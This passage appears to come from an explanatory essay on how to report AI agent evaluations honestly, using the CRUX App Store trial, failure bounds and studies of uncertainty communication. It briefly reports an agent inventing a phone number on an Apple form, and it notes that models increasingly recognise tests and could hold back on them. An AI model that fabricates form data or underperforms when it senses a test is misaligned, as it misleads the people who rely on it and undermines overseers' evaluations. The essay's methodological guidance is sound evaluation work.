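The judging entry should describe the check itself. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, so a report should say that such changes "passed the tests", not that they are "ready to use". In the reporting part of their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues also call for comparisons with people and with a trivial agent that does nothing useful. SWE-Lancer's developers reported neither. If a benchmark has faults that can't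 be removed, Zhu and colleagues want its developers to estimate how much those faults affect the scores, if necessary by checking a sample of tasks. Kapoor and colleagues recommend releasing the logs too, so that outsiders can check the other entries.

A reported average should specify whether it covers only the questions tested or the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the US standards agency's statistical guidance, NIST AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. If an agent always gets the same 80 out of 100 booking tasks right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and repeating the test adds no information. But if those tasks are a random sample of the bookings that a hotel handles, the agent's accuracy on all of them could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. The hotel's manager needs an estimate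 of the generalized accuracy. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the questions in a test without differing significantly on the wider population, so a small lead on a leaderboard may not matter to users.

An average score also doesn't show how reliable a model is, as NIST found with two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models scored roughly 83%. On questions about simple tables of data, a model's results on any given question were fairly consistent. On questions about whether arguments were logically valid, the same model was more likely to get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. The first pattern is better for users who need dependable answers, because they can learn which questions the model gets wrong.

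Reports of failures need the expiry entry most, because a failure may stop being informative as soon as someone releases a stronger model or builds a better scaffold. A success is more likely to stay informative. Once one agent has published an app, later ones can probably do it too unless Apple changes its process.

### One app, three ways

The first CRUX trial could support opposite stories. An enthusiast might write, "AI can now build and publish iPhone apps on its own for $25." A sceptic might write, "AI needed $1,000 and five human rescues to publish a trivial breathing app, and it lied to Apple."

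An accurate statement is longer:

In early 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. This was its only full attempt, after two rehearsals that stopped before submission. The run cost about $1,000, including $25 to build and submit the app. People intervened five times, and the evaluators judged one intervention avoidable. The agent also invented a phone number, and Apple approved the app anyway. The trial doesn't show how often such an agent would succeed, or how it would handle a rejection.

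The accurate version names the model and scaffold instead of "AI", because the run is weak evidence about other agents. It describes what happened in one attempt instead of using "can now", because even an agent that succeeds 5% of the time can succeed once. It also replaces "apps" with "a simple iPhone app", because nobody tested a complicated one.

Both prices are correct, and each writer picked the one that suited the story. The trial cost $1,000, but most of that went on checking every five minutes for Apple's reply, so a spammer would pay closer to $25 for each extra app. Readers need both figures and an explanation of the difference.

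Giving both the total number of human interventions and the number that were avoidable lets readers judge how independent the agent was. Saying that it worked "on its own" would be false. "Five human rescues" gives the right number but suggests that the agent failed each time, when the evaluators attributed four of the interventions to Apple's rules or their own set-up.

The word "lied" implies an intention to deceive, which the logs don't establish. The evaluators suggest the agent may have invented the phone number because they had told it that it was being evaluated, but they aren't sure. "Invented" describes what the agent did without implying a motive. The enthusiast's version leaves out the invented number, which anyone thinking of letting an agent fill in official forms would want to know about.

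"Trivial" fairly describes the programming, but the trial was mainly about certificates, forms and Apple's review. A sceptical reader at Apple could conclude that there was nothing to prepare for, while the evaluators were warning the company about spam. An enthusiastic reader might hand an agent a product launch without a plan for a rejection.

A headline is too short to include all of this, but it can be consistent with it, for example "AI agent gets a simple iPhone app into the App Store with some human help".

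### Reporting a failure

"The agent failed" is as incomplete as "the agent succeeded", and it can be more dangerous if people rely on it to decide that they are safe. Imagine that testers ask an agent to break into a copy of a hospital's network, and that it fails 20 times. A newspaper might report that AI can't hack hospitals. A better report would say:

"With a budget of $500 a run, this agent failed in all 20 attempts to break into this test network. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 14%. The testers tried four prompts and one scaffold, and they left the model's safety filters on."

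If an agent fails 20 times in a row, the upper bound on its success rate is 14% at 95% confidence. The bound is 95% after one failure, 45% after five and 26% after ten. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures and no successes. That would cost $300,000 at $1,000 per run, the cost of the first CRUX run, so testers will usually have to report a high upper bound for long tasks.

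The bound also accounts only for bad luck in the set-up that the testers used. It doesn't show what the agent could achieve in a better one. However many times testers had run GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard scaffold, they would not have learned how much better it did in another. A report of failure therefore needs a note on elicitation, covering which prompts, tools and effort settings the testers tried, how long they spent, and whether results were still improving when they stopped. If they were, the failure is weak evidence of the most the agent can do.

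The reason for the failure also matters. The International Network advises evaluators to check the records of failed runs for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. If the hospital agent refused to attack, the test is evidence about its filters rather than its skill, and an attacker who removes the filters may do better. If it found a way in but ran out of money, its failure is weak evidence that a hospital is safe from such an attack.

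Failures to find something need the same treatment:

- "AI doesn't help novices with dangerous biology" could become: "In a mid-2025 trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the central tasks. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6." The phrase "no significant difference" is correct, but many readers will take it to mean "no difference".
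- "We have had no incidents" could become: "We searched 3,000 runs and found no unauthorised access." If the search would have caught every case, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. If it would have caught only half, the limit is one in 500.
- "The agent behaved safely" could become: "The agent took no forbidden action in 200 test runs, and we don't know whether it recognised them as tests." METR's notes for November 2026 describe recent models as increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because something in the environment looks fake.

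Kapoor and colleagues argue that this kind of awareness matters less in tests of capability, because an agent that succeeds has shown the ability whether or not it knew it was being tested. That is right for successes, but a failure may not show that the agent lacks the ability, since an agent that recognises a test could in principle hold back.

### Numbers, words and trust

Evaluators may worry that people will stop believing them if they report ranges and caveats. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure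 "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement produced a statistically significant drop. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, they found small losses of trust from ranges and larger ones from words:

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
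|---|---|---|
| Numeric range | −0.15 standard deviations | −0.03, not significant |
| Explicit verbal statement | −0.55 standard deviations | −0.21 standard deviations |

In an experiment on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain, but had no significant effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. In one of the study's online experiments, adding the word "estimated" didn't make the number seem any less certain.

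Later research mostly supports this. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and found that giving a range might slightly reduce trust in the number but didn't affect trust in its source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of those studies used fictitious communicators, though, and people may react differently to a company or laboratory they already have opinions about.

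Reporting uncertainty can make information seem less trustworthy. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, a pair of randomised trials about a public health measure, found that adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary had this effect in Norway. The effect in the United States was smaller and not significant. The kind of uncertainty may matter too. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting a lack of consensus had a small negative effect (−0.12). METR's 95% interval expresses a gap in knowledge, while a dispute over whether its tasks represent real work is closer to a lack of consensus.

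A range describes a measurement's precision better than a vague phrase does. It damages trust less and contains more information, since "somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost anything. People also differ widely in what they take words such as "likely" to mean. A number avoids that ambiguity but can look more scientific than it is. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, notes that people's intuitive numerical probabilities tend to be overconfident. METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic was useful because METR made clear that it was a judgement, and a writer who repeats the figure should make that clear too.

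These experiments didn't involve AI, and most of their ranges were much narrower than those for agents. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, once ran from under two hours to over 20. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling a range didn't significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. A report that gives a wide interval should therefore also say what it means, for example that the model might fail most eight-hour tasks or complete most of them.

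People who assumed that a time horizon was exact should rely on it somewhat less once they learn its interval.

### Should evaluators stage dramatic demonstrations?

The argument for staging a vivid demonstration is that few people change their plans because of a statistic, however well reported, while a film of an agent breaking into a mock hospital might persuade a real hospital to fix its network. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), a meta-analysis, indirectly supports this. Stories significantly increased people's perception of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on circumstances.

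However, a story can raise people's sense of risk without informing them, and a misleading story may be as persuasive as a true one. ChaosGPT's video could have made people more afraid of agents in 2023 even if they learned almost nothing from it about what agents could do.

The main argument against staging a demonstration is that people lose trust when they learn how it was done. Devin's Upwork video became much less convincing once a programmer compared it with the client's actual request. If a safety organisation did something similar, sceptics could use it to dismiss the organisation's sound research too. Research on vaccine communication suggests that early candour limits the loss of trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that a vaccine was less effective than a government representative had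 first indicated. Trust in the representative generally fell, but less among people who had heard about the uncertainty at the start.

Disclosing uncertainty can make people less willing to act. In the trials in Norway and the United States, people who learned how uncertain the benefit of wearing glasses against COVID-19 was became less likely to say that they would wear them. Someone who stages a demonstration to provoke action therefore has a motive to leave out the 13 failed attempts before the successful one, which is a good reason to agree on the disclosures before filming.

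A staged demonstration can inform people if it meets these conditions:

- It supports a claim about what an agent can do, and makes no claim about what agents usually do or want to do.
- The instructions, the number of attempts and any disabled filters appear in the film itself, because people will share clips without the accompanying report.
- The evaluators have already measured the ability, and they show a typical success or say that they chose an unusual one.
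- Independent experts can examine the full record, in private if publishing it would help attackers.
- People who could fix the problem hear about it first, as Apple did before the CRUX team published.

A caption for the mock hospital could read, "We told this agent to attack and turned off its safety filters. It broke into our copy of a hospital network on its 14th attempt." The result is still alarming with this caption, and a hospital would have good reason to act on it. Evaluators shouldn't publish a scene that stops being frightening once it has a caption like this.

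This kind of demonstration is most useful when a single success is enough to matter, as with a break-in. It is weak evidence that an agent is reliable or that AI is about to replace a profession, because those claims depend on how often the agent succeeds.

### Questions for a viral agent story

A journalist or official who sees a striking story about an agent rarely has time to fill in a whole form. A few questions will usually show how much the story can support, and an unanswered question is a reason to make a weaker claim:

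| Question | If nobody can answer it |
|---|---|
| What exactly did people tell the agent to do? | Don't present the behaviour as the agent's own idea |
| How many attempts were there, and how did the others end? | Say that the result is possible, and don't suggest that it is typical |
| What did people do during the run? | Leave out "on its own" and "autonomous" |
| Which model, scaffold and budget produced the result? | Write "an agent", not "AI" |
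| Who checked the outcome, apart from the agent and its developer? | Attribute the claim to whoever made it |
| If the agent failed, how hard did anyone try to make it succeed? | Write "did not", not "cannot" |
| If it caused harm, how many other runs did anyone examine? | Don't call such incidents common or rare |

A reporter with time for only one question should ask about the other attempts if the agent succeeded, and about how much the testers did to bring out its full ability if it failed. The exception is a result anyone can verify directly, such as a computer-checked proof. For the Navier–Stokes problem, a reporter would learn more by asking what the agents cost and how much the staff guided them.
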